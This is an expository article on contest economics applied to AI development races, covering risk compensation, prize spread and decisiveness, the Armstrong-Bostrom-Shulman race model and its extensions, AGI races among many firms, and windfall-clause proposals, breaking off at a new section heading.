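# Winner-take-all and shared prizes in AI development contests, and how they affect risk compensation

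## Contests, prizes and risk compensation: the basic ideas

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each participant's reward depends on its performance relative to rivals. Patent races, lawsuits, elections and sports tournaments are contests, and so is the competition among companies developing advanced AI. In AI, however, a developer with given resources and technology may have to accept a higher chance of disaster to get a more capable system. Researchers call this the safety-performance tradeoff. How much risk developers accept depends partly on whether the winner takes the whole prize or the losers earn something too, and on whether luck affects who wins.

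Suppose two developers, A and B, learn of the same safety technique on the same day. Each was about to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the technique would cut that to 4% with no loss of capability. Each can now release the system it had planned at the lower risk, or try to beat the other by building a more capable system, with the risk rising back towards 10%. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app for exploring a model of AI competition, starts from a similar puzzle, in which every relevant company and government receives a safety breakthrough, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before. A large part of its answer is that competition pushes companies to use the safety gain to outdo their rivals.

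### Risk compensation and the offset

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The usual example is a driver who starts wearing a seat belt and then takes corners faster. Economists have looked for the effect on ordinary roads and on motor-racing tracks, and the evidence from the tracks is stronger. Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation*, recalls a thought experiment that makes the effect hard to deny altogether. If seat belts were banned and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, people would obviously drive more carefully. In AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes models more reliable. Trammell conjectures, without offering measurements, that it may therefore have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise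 would.

The offset is the fraction of a safety improvement's expected risk reduction that risk compensation uses up. Write R₀ for the risk before the improvement, R₁ for the risk after it if nobody changed their behaviour, and R₂ for the risk once everybody has adjusted. Then

offset = (R₂ − R₁) / (R₀ − R₁).

For A and B, R₀ is 10% and R₁ is 4%. If they continue development until the risk reaches 6%, the offset is one third, which is partial. If the risk reaches 10%, the offset is full, and the breakthrough has increased capability but not safety. If it reaches 13%, the offset is 150%, which is more than full, and the world would have been safer without the breakthrough.

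Trammell illustrates a more than full offset with aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work made flying worth the risk and so raised the number of accidents, while later work made each flight far safer. Modeling Cooperation treats such an offset as an edge case that needs restrictive assumptions and is very unlikely in practice. Trammell thinks it should sometimes happen even without a rival, though he too expects the offset to be partial as a rule. In most activities the gains from recklessness are limited, and people take time to adjust, during which the safety gain is intact.

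Developers can also offset outside safety work by doing less of their own. Economists call this crowding out, and Trammell distinguishes it from risk compensation, in which developers respond with more capability or wider use.

### Three ways to award the same prize

Suppose the market is worth 100, and A's performance is 60 on a common scale while B's is 40. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compares three ways of rewarding such performances. With these numbers, they give the following results.

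| Rule | A receives | B receives | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 and 0 |
| Lottery weighted by performance | 100 with probability 60% | 100 with probability 40% | 60 and 40 |
| Division in proportion to performance | 60 for certain | 40 for certain | 60 and 40 |

To get from performance to probability one needs a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' performance levels into each one's chance of winning. Economists mostly use two. The ratio form, which goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying, makes A's chance

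P = y₁ʳ / (y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two performances. The difference form looks only at the gap between them and follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(y₁ − y₂))).

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, introduced the second formula as an alternative that the literature had ignored. He noted that P in either formula can mean a probability of victory or a share of the prize.

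The exponent r and the coefficient k measure decisiveness, that is, how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. For performances of 60 and 40:

| r in the ratio form | k in the difference form | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 98% |

When decisiveness is zero, the contest is a coin toss. As decisiveness grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, however small the lead. Values in between can be understood as reflecting noise. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, survey derivations in which a competitor's measured result combines effort with a random shock, and the best result wins. If the shock adds to effort and has a particular bell-like distribution, the difference form follows exactly; if it multiplies effort, a suitable distribution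 gives the ratio form. Low decisiveness then means that luck matters much more than effort. For AI, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tie decisiveness to how well developers know how to make progress. Today's lead probably counts for a lot if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, but for less if nobody knows which algorithm will work.

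The two forms agree in the table only because of the performances chosen. Doubling both performances, to 120 and 80, leaves A's chance of winning at 60% under the ratio form with r = 1, but raises it to 69% under the difference form with k = 0.02. Adding 60 to both original performances instead lowers A's chance to 55% under the ratio form and leaves it at 60% under the difference form. A competitor that makes no effort has no chance under the ratio form if its rival makes any effort, but still has some chance under the difference form. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic for such a competitor to have some chance wherever information is imperfect and the loser has somewhere to retreat to.

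Which form suits AI depends on how a lead is measured. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures performance by the date on which a lab reaches a given level of capability. The difference form is natural for this measure, because moving every lab's date forward by a month should not change any lab's odds. With the decisiveness that Gan fits, even a long head start leaves the outcome fairly open in the model. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level.

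### Prize spread is not decisiveness

"Winner-take-all" can refer to how unequal the rewards are or to how surely a lead earns the larger reward. Cason and colleagues use it in the first sense, applying it both to the rule that the best performer wins and to the lottery, because one competitor gets the whole prize either way. Gan uses it in the second sense, only for the limit in which the first lab to arrive is almost sure to win.

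The prize spread measures inequality as the difference between what the winner and a loser receive, divided by the total reward. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, the spread is 1. If they get 75 and 25, it is 0.5. Spread and decisiveness can vary independently. If a government chose one licence holder by lottery, the spread would be 1 but decisiveness would be zero, so applicants would have no reason to hurry. If the faster developer were certain to win but earned only slightly more than the slower one, hurrying would also bring little benefit.

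A competitor's incentive to improve is the product of the two. One more unit of performance raises A's expected reward by

total reward × spread × (increase in A's chance of winning).

In the difference form the last term is k × P × (1 − P), which is largest when the rivals are level. When they are level, halving the spread weakens the incentive as much as halving k, so an observer who sees only how hard the rivals race cannot tell the two changes apart. Gan faces this problem because the labs' speed determines only the product of the decisiveness, k, and the spread. Gan therefore assumes the spread and fits k to it.

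Prize spread and decisiveness affect incentives differently when the rivals are not tied. A smaller spread weakens the incentive by the same proportion whatever the gap between them. Raising decisiveness from k = 0.02 to k = 0.20 multiplies the incentive by ten when A and B are level. When A leads by 20, the same change lowers the gain in the chance of winning from one more unit of performance, from 0.48 to 0.35 percentage points, because the result is already close to settled. Greater decisiveness therefore strengthens the incentive most for closely matched competitors and can weaken it for others.

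A competitor's stake is what it keeps if it loses the contest but no disaster happens. The stake affects caution as well as effort, because a lab with a stake of zero has nothing to protect except its chance of winning. In Gan's model, each of three labs keeps a business worth 1 if the industry avoids catastrophe, and the winner gets a further 3. The total is 6, with 4 for the winner and 1 for each loser, and the spread is 0.5.

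If a hazard is shared, meaning that a disaster harms every competitor, each lab bears only part of the risk it creates, so even a lab with a large stake will give too little weight to the danger. Suppose A and B each expect to earn 50. If A takes a step that adds one percentage point to the chance that both lose everything, it reduces its own expected earnings by 0.5 and their combined expected earnings by 1. A will take the step whenever it brings in more than 0.5. A's calculation also leaves out losses to people outside the industry.

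### When a lottery and a division are worth the same

In the example, a 60% chance of 100 and a certain 60 have the same expected value. This holds for any performances, because both rules multiply the same prize by the same P, which is a probability in the lottery and a share in the proportional division. A risk-neutral competitor, who cares only about the average outcome, therefore has the same reason to improve under both rules. Cason and colleagues derive identical equilibrium efforts for the two. In one version of their set-up, that effort is 34.6, compared with 70.7 when the best performer always wins.

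So dividing the prize does not in itself make a race less intense. A fixed split of 75 to 25 weakens the incentive to win, because winning adds only 50. Division by market share may not weaken it, because each extra percentage point of the market is worth exactly as much as an extra percentage point of probability in the lottery. A and B could compete as hard as they would for the whole prize and still end up with nearly equal revenues, and so a very small observed spread.

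This equivalence breaks easily, and the best-known reason is attitudes to risk. Suppose A values money by its square root, so that each further unit matters less. The certain 60 is then worth about 7.7 to A, and the lottery only 6. If A starts level with B, one more percentage point adds 0.10 to the value of the lottery but only 0.07 to the value of the division, so the lottery gives A a stronger incentive to compete. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study competitors with such diminishing returns and conclude that the two contests need separate analysis in all but the simplest settings. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that risk aversion makes no difference when effort determines shares of the prize. The two results are compatible because the papers treat costs differently. In Skaperdas and Gan, a competitor receives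 its share minus its costs for certain, so it chooses the effort that leaves it the largest sum, however cautious it is. Dickson and colleagues count the cost of effort separately from the value of the reward, so diminishing returns affect how much effort competitors make. For lotteries, the direction of risk aversion's effect is less clear, and Schmidt, Shupp and Walker describe its impact as indeterminate across many kinds of contest.

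Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in, also makes the lottery and the division differ in value. Suppose A borrows 30 to compete and has no other assets. Under division, A earns 60, repays the loan and keeps 30. Under the lottery, A keeps 70 if it wins and defaults if it loses, which is worth 42 on average. The extra 12 is the lenders' average loss. A developer financed in this way therefore prefers the lottery even if it is risk-neutral.

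When a technology is dangerous, the overall risk also depends on whose system can cause a disaster. Suppose A's system has a 10% chance of causing one and B's has a 20% chance. If only the winner of the lottery deploys, the overall risk is 14%. If A and B divide the market, both systems are in use, and the risk is 28% if failures are independent. If each system's danger shrinks in proportion to its market share, the risk is again about 14%. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for both possibilities, that only the winner's safety decides the outcome or that the losers' choices count too. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

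Finally, the total may not be fixed. Vousden and Long (2008), in *Risk-averse rent seeking with shared rents*, point out that a single winner makes sense for a monopoly or a government contract, which nobody can split, while shares make sense for divisible rewards. But splitting a market can change its size. A monopolist might earn 100, while two rivals that undercut each other's prices might earn 70 between them, making A's 60% worth 42. The total can also grow with performance if better AI systems bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, and then a developer's gain no longer comes entirely at its rival's expense.

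### Level of risk and response to safety

Any prize structure should be assessed separately on how much risk competitors take and on what fraction of a safety improvement they offset by taking more risk. A structure that does badly on one may not do badly on the other. Modeling Cooperation gives a reason to think so, based on the performance ceiling, the level above which more performance is impossible or too costly whatever risk a developer accepts.

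In a reckless contest, both developers might already be at maximum performance, with a 30% risk of disaster. A technique that halves the risk would lower it to 15%. The developers can't increase performance any further, so none of that reduction would be offset. In a more cautious contest, the developers might hold back enough to keep the risk at 10%. The same technique would lower it to 5%, but they would then find it worthwhile to increase performance until the risk reached 9%, an offset of 80%. Safety research reduces risk far more in the reckless contest, but that contest is still more dangerous, with a risk of 15% compared with 9%.

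## Models of all-or-nothing and probabilistic victory

The best-known formal models of an AI race are about how much safety developers give up to win. Two of them differ almost only in how the winner is determined. The best performer always wins in the older model but is only more likely to win in the newer one, so comparing them shows how risk changes when the best performer is no longer certain to win. A third model, from 2026, varies the number of racers.

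### A race that the highest score wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner runs its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because their systems never run.

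A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can reflect hostility, but also how much the team loses by being beaten. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to firms and gives two reasons why a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster: being first may bring only a modest advantage, and a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

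The loser's stake, 1 − e, works like a consolation prize that grows as e falls. The winner still gets 1, so this prize adds to the total reward. In a race between two teams, the total reward from a success is 2 − e, which rises from 1 to 1.5 as e falls from 1 to 0.5. Over the same range, the prize spread, e/(2 − e), falls from 1 to one third.

The loser's reward relative to the winner's affects the teams' choices, but the size of the total does not. Since a disaster is worth zero and the teams have no other costs, multiplying every payoff by the same number changes no decision. A fixed prize of 100 split 67 to 33 therefore gives the same incentives as e = 0.5. However, the split takes 33 away from the winner, while a fall in enmity reduces nobody's payoff.

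### How a lead becomes safety

In a contest between two teams that know each other's capability, D is the leader's capability minus the follower's. If D = 0.3, the leader can be 30 percentage points safer than the follower and still tie. The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium follows in three steps if ties go to the leader.

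1. If the leader's safety is L, the follower can win only with a safety level below L − D. Just below that level it would win and get about L − D. By letting the leader win it gets (1 − e)L.
2. Overtaking pays if L − D is more than (1 − e)L, which is the same as L > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety of D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1, without tempting the follower to overtake.
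3. When D/e is below 1, the follower stops the leader from being any safer by matching its score. That takes a safety level of D/e − D, or (1 − e)D/e. If the leader then took more precautions, it would lose to a less safe rival.

The leader's safety is thus the smaller of 1 and D/e, as Armstrong and colleagues found, and the follower's is 1 − e times as much. For D = 0.3:

| Enmity e | Equivalent split of 100 | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
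|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 67 to 33 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 59 to 41 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, so the follower affects the risk only by threatening to overtake. When the winner takes the whole prize, the follower drops every precaution to reach its maximum performance, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. Paying the loser 41 out of 100 makes overtaking unattractive even when the leader is completely safe.

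If the teams are level (D = 0), however, the consolation prize does not make them any safer. D/e is then zero for any enmity above zero, so even a split of 51 to 49 leaves both teams without precautions. The smallest cut in safety turns a tie into certain victory, so each team keeps undercutting the other until no safety is left. Few real contests are that sensitive to small differences in safety, which is the main reason to be careful with the numbers in the table.

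### More teams and more information

To find the average risk across many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, capability usually matters more than skimping on safety. They compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers think this is close to the situation of AI researchers who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows every team's capability.

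In the first and simplest case, if one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The expected loss is ε/n, because the extra danger in its own system matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team's precautions are less likely to matter.

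With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, this happens because extra teams shrink the expected gap between first and second place, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five, and the leader is less safe when the gap is smaller.

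Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. If the teams could see each other's capabilities, the same increase in teams would raise the risk from 10% to 22%. The benefit also depends on each added team having its own chance of being highly capable, which would not hold if one large team split up.

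Risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', so Armstrong and colleagues call information about capabilities an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm. But making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public. Capability counts for little at these values, and a team that can see it is well behind has less reason to take risks.

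### When the better performer may lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep these payoffs and the score c − s, but the higher score no longer guarantees a win. They model two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, which could be AI. Each state's chance of winning follows the difference form of the contest success function, with decisiveness written as m instead of k. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m = 2 and 73% of the time when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

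Level rivals show best what luck changes. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, as before, and the cost is ε/2, because the team wins half the time. Gain and cost balance at

s = 2/(me),

or at 1 if that is smaller. With m = 10 and a winner-take-all prize, both teams choose a safety of 0.2. Halving e raises it to 0.4, and so does halving m. A consolation prize now helps even teams that are exactly level, which it could not do when victory was certain. If the product of m and e is 2 or less, neither team cuts any corners.

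For unequal teams the effect of m is less simple. With e = 1, each team's best level of safety is 1 divided by m times its rival's chance of winning, again with a maximum of 1. Solving for both teams at once with D = 0.3 gives:

| Decisiveness m | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Follower's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 42% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 38% | 55% |
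| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 18% | 76% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 7% | 75% |
| without limit | 0.30 | 0 | 0% | 70% |

Lower decisiveness has two opposing effects on risk. The follower, which is always the less safe team, wins more often, and this raises the risk. But cutting corners also raises a team's chance of winning by less, so both teams become safer. In the lower half of the table, the first effect is slightly stronger, so a race with a little luck is more dangerous than one whose winner is certain. Below about m = 20, the second effect is much stronger, and the risk drops from 76% to 6%.

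This explains why Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for public information than for the other two cases. When states know only their own capability, or no one's, risk always rises with m unless it is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher as m becomes infinite than as it approaches zero. In their simulations, which average over all possible gaps, risk rises steeply and then declines mildly beyond about m = 20, much as it does for the single gap in the table.

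A prize won largely by luck is usually safer than one the best performer is sure to win, even though the loser gets nothing either way. This result relies on developers knowing how much luck there is. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know m, and note that a state might cut corners in a race it considers mostly luck if it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive.

### Openness and secrecy

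Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Armstrong and colleagues had also found that public knowledge makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The two scores are then nearly equal, so even a little luck means the leader is no longer almost certain to win, and both sides restore their precautions. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they assume they are behind. Their scores tend to be further from their rivals', so a little luck hardly changes either side's chances, and safety recovers more slowly as m falls.

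The threshold isn't especially high. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time, and a lead of 0.3 about 86%. The threshold also depends on the other values chosen. For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues again give the same risk with and without openness, 49%, once victory is certain.

More generally, if victory is certain and μ is at least 1 + e, openness adds danger when

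μ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

(The published article by Emery-Xu and colleagues has a cube in place of the first square, but the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a square.) With e = 0.9 the condition always holds in that range, but with e = 0.3 it holds only if μ is above about 2. So openness can be the safer choice even in a perfectly decisive race when losers do fairly well.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared how many missiles it had.

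The model's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could accurately forecast the remaining time, and money and secrecy followed. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so losing would have done more harm just as progress became more predictable. Since the product of m and e drives the choices of evenly matched rivals, the case can't show which of the two mattered. Both stories fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and neither measures how much risk either side took.

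### If losers are dangerous too

Up to this point only the winner's system could cause a disaster. That suits a race in which the first success ends all other projects, but it fits poorly with a market where several companies release systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the winner's safety count for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. If neither state knows its capability, this multiplies the safety that both choose by

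γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With e = 0.9 and equal weights, the factor is 0.55, so states that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 choose 0.44. Each state is less careful because its precautions now partly protect its rival's success, which it hardly values. Overall safety also depends more on the weaker state, which tends to be less careful. In the simulations, risk rises steadily with the loser's weight in all three information cases.

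This result complicates the case for shared prizes, because dividing the market can also put the losers' systems into use. For evenly matched rivals with m = 10, moving from winner-take-all to a 67 to 33 split doubles their safety from 0.2 to 0.4 if only the winner's system runs. If both systems run under the split and count equally, safety rises only to 0.3, half the improvement.

Even that may be optimistic, since γ averages the two safety levels. If each system can independently cause a disaster, as in Gan's model, two systems with a safety of 0.44 carry a combined risk of 81%, compared with 56% when their safety levels are averaged.

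### If rivals disagree about the danger

In these models, all developers agree on how much risk a given level of safety carries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious one may then determine the outcome. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties tends to be the one that acts when any of them can act alone.

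The race with certain victory shows how much a disagreement about risk could matter. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.6. If the follower believes that every risk is only four fifths of its true size, the leader's safety has to fall to 0.35 before the follower stops wanting to overtake. This raises the true risk from 40% to 65%. At a safety of 0.35, the follower thinks the leader will succeed with probability 0.48, which is worth 0.24 to the follower. To overtake, the follower would have to lower its own safety to 0.05, where it estimates its chance of success is also 0.24.

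If the leader is the optimist and the follower judges correctly, nothing changes. The leader still chooses 0.6 because it wants to be as safe as it can without losing, and the follower's temptation sets that limit. So the least cautious developer does not always decide the outcome, at least when the better performer is sure to win. The follower's view matters most, and its optimism can do harm even if it neither wins the race nor releases anything.

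Rivals may also agree on the odds but differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state will lower its own safety when its rival minds a disaster less, even if the state's values have not changed.

### If there is no finish line

The modeled teams choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, and a single event then determines who wins and whether disaster occurs. Real developers watch each other and adjust, which calls for models that unfold over time. They may also be competing for a prize that nobody wins permanently. According to a critique in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line, and knowledge leaks to rivals so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up.

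In the models above, such leaks have two opposing effects on the leader's safety. If a follower can soon copy the winner, losing is less bad, so e falls and the leader can be safer. But copying also shrinks the lead D, which makes the leader less safe. With certain victory, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio D/e, so leaks that halve both leave it unchanged.

Emery-Xu and colleagues identify another limit in the 2023 manuscript of their article. The models assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and that developers know what their safety research will achieve. If the results are uncertain, a state that dislikes uncertainty will invest less in safety, which makes the race more dangerous.

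### More firms with the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each added team also adds its talent to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead separates the number of racers from their total resources. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, total speed rises, and so does the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

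A simple example can show why. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of the industry's total speed, and identical firms together put 50 of their 100 units into speed. With two firms, moving one more unit from safety to speed raises a firm's chance by about 1 percentage point. With ten firms, the same unit adds 1.8 points, because rivals hold a larger share of the total speed. The firm also risks less by moving the unit, since its weaker safety matters only if it wins, which happens half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. A single firm with all 100 units would have no rival to outpace, and would bear the extra risk every time.

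This makes the result about the number of labs firmer than the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where having more teams could sometimes be safer because a strong team was more likely to win. Dividing a fixed pool adds no strength. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on how many there are.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms below that size and a negative one above it, but they race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists teach, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

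Suppose that success brings the winner 100, doom costs every firm 100, and doom has a 60% probability if any firm races. The winner's expected payoff is then −20, and every firm would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that stays out while its rivals race expects −60. If it joins as one of ten equal racers and leaves the probability of doom unchanged, its 10% chance of winning raises its expected payoff to −56.

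*Racing to the Precipice* could not have produced this result. Its teams cannot choose to stay out, and they never expect a loss, because a disaster is worth zero and every other outcome is worth zero or more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume entry, though they note that most states have never tried to build a nuclear weapon.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that making a catastrophe worse does not slow the race, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when to deploy. With the invented figures, too, joining would still be better than staying out by 4 if each firm lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100.

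The cancellation depends on the firm believing that its entry leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose its entry raises the probability of doom from 60% to 61%. If the loss from doom is 100, joining is still better than staying out by about 3, but if the loss is 1,000, joining is worse by about 6. The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter a firm that thinks its conduct affects the danger. It is least likely to deter a firm with many rivals, which can tell itself that they would cause the same result without it.

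In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom at arrival reverses when the number of competitors passes the critical size. With few competitors, more resources can improve safety because firms spend part of them on precautions, so limits on computing power could backfire. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda favours combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability.

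## Models of shared and market-share rewards

The models above take the loser's reward as given. A loser may receive something because the winner promised to give away part of its profits, because customers buy from several companies, or because the loser owns a business that continues after it loses. Some of these arrangements make developers much more careful, while others leave their choices unchanged.

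### Promising to give profits away

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large future profits. The rates rise with profits, as in an income tax. A company would donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of that between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. With profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, it would owe $488 billion, about a tenth of its profits.

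The proposal was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether such a clause would also make the race safer. It starts from Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the highest score wins, and lets firms pledge a fraction t of the winner's profits. Let v be the value of a donated dollar to any firm, compared with a dollar that the winner keeps. If the winner's system works, the payoffs are:

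- for the winner, 1 − t + tv;
- for each loser, (1 − t)(1 − e) + tv.

As before, only the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's affects safety. The firms therefore behave as if there were no clause and enmity were

e′ = e(1 − t) / (1 − t + tv).

If firms care nothing for the causes that receive the money, v is zero and e′ equals e. The pledge then shrinks the payoffs of winner and loser alike, and the race stays exactly as dangerous. If v is above zero, losers gain from the donation too, so e′ falls and the firms take more precautions. For two firms with public capabilities, e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the formulas give these averages over all possible races:

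| Share pledged | Value of a donated dollar | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0 | 23% | 0.29 |
| Half | 0.2 | 19% | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.8 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0.2 | 0% | 0.20 |
| All | 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 |

A full pledge removes the risk because the winner and the losers get the same payoff, so no firm has a reason to cut corners. Firms might not agree to it, though. In the model the clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so each firm compares everybody joining with nobody joining. Its expected payoff is 0.58 without a clause and v, the value it places on a donated dollar, with a full pledge. It therefore gains from the pledge if it values a donated dollar at more than 58 cents.

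Firms are more willing to sign a clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, a firm expects a payoff of only 0.33 without a clause, so it needs to value a donated dollar at only 33 cents to sign. Some firms would then sign even though they would rather a rival kept the money than donated it. These thresholds are low partly because enmity affects safety so strongly in this model.

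The clause's effect also depends on where the loser's reward comes from. In the payoffs above, it shrinks along with the winner's profits, as it might if the loser owned shares in the winner. A loser that lives off its own business would not suffer in this way. Take the race with D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, in which the risk was 40%, and suppose the winner gives up a tenth of its profits, roughly what O'Keefe and colleagues would ask of the $5 trillion company. The risk becomes:

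| What happens to the tenth | Loser's reward shrinks with the winner's profits | Loser's reward comes from its own business |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to causes worth nothing to either firm | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| It goes to causes worth 80 cents per dollar to both | 34.7% | 26.5% |
| The loser receives it | 22.9% | 10.0% |

Paying the loser works best because each dollar lowers the winner's reward and raises the loser's. A windfall clause raises the loser's reward only indirectly, by funding something the loser happens to value. But direct payments between rivals might conflict with competition law, since companies that share profits have less reason to compete on price.

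### Would the winner pay?

The expected cost of signing a windfall clause is far smaller than the bill a firm faces if it wins. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and put the expected present cost of its pledge at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that directors could lawfully sign, because American courts judge such a decision by what the company could expect at the time. By the time the bill is due, the winner has already made its safety decisions, so paying prevents no disaster. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms might use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying, or refuse outright. The 2021 paper adds that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

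Firms that doubt the winner will honor its pledge take more risk during the race. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, a pledge of 45% produces full safety if a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to the firms. If they expect only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, the same pledge only lowers the risk from 40% to 26%.

Firms may also regret the pledge during the race, when they learn who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that they would rarely want to withdraw, which is right for close races but not for races with a large lead. With D = 0.3, the 45% pledge raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.91 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.64. But a leader with a lead of at least e is already fully safe, so a pledge costs it money without making it safer. In the example with two firms and μ = 2, the paper's formulas imply that the leader would be better off without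 a full pledge in 64% of races, even if it values a donated dollar at 80 cents. An early pledge therefore needs to be hard to withdraw from.

### Winning customers with safety

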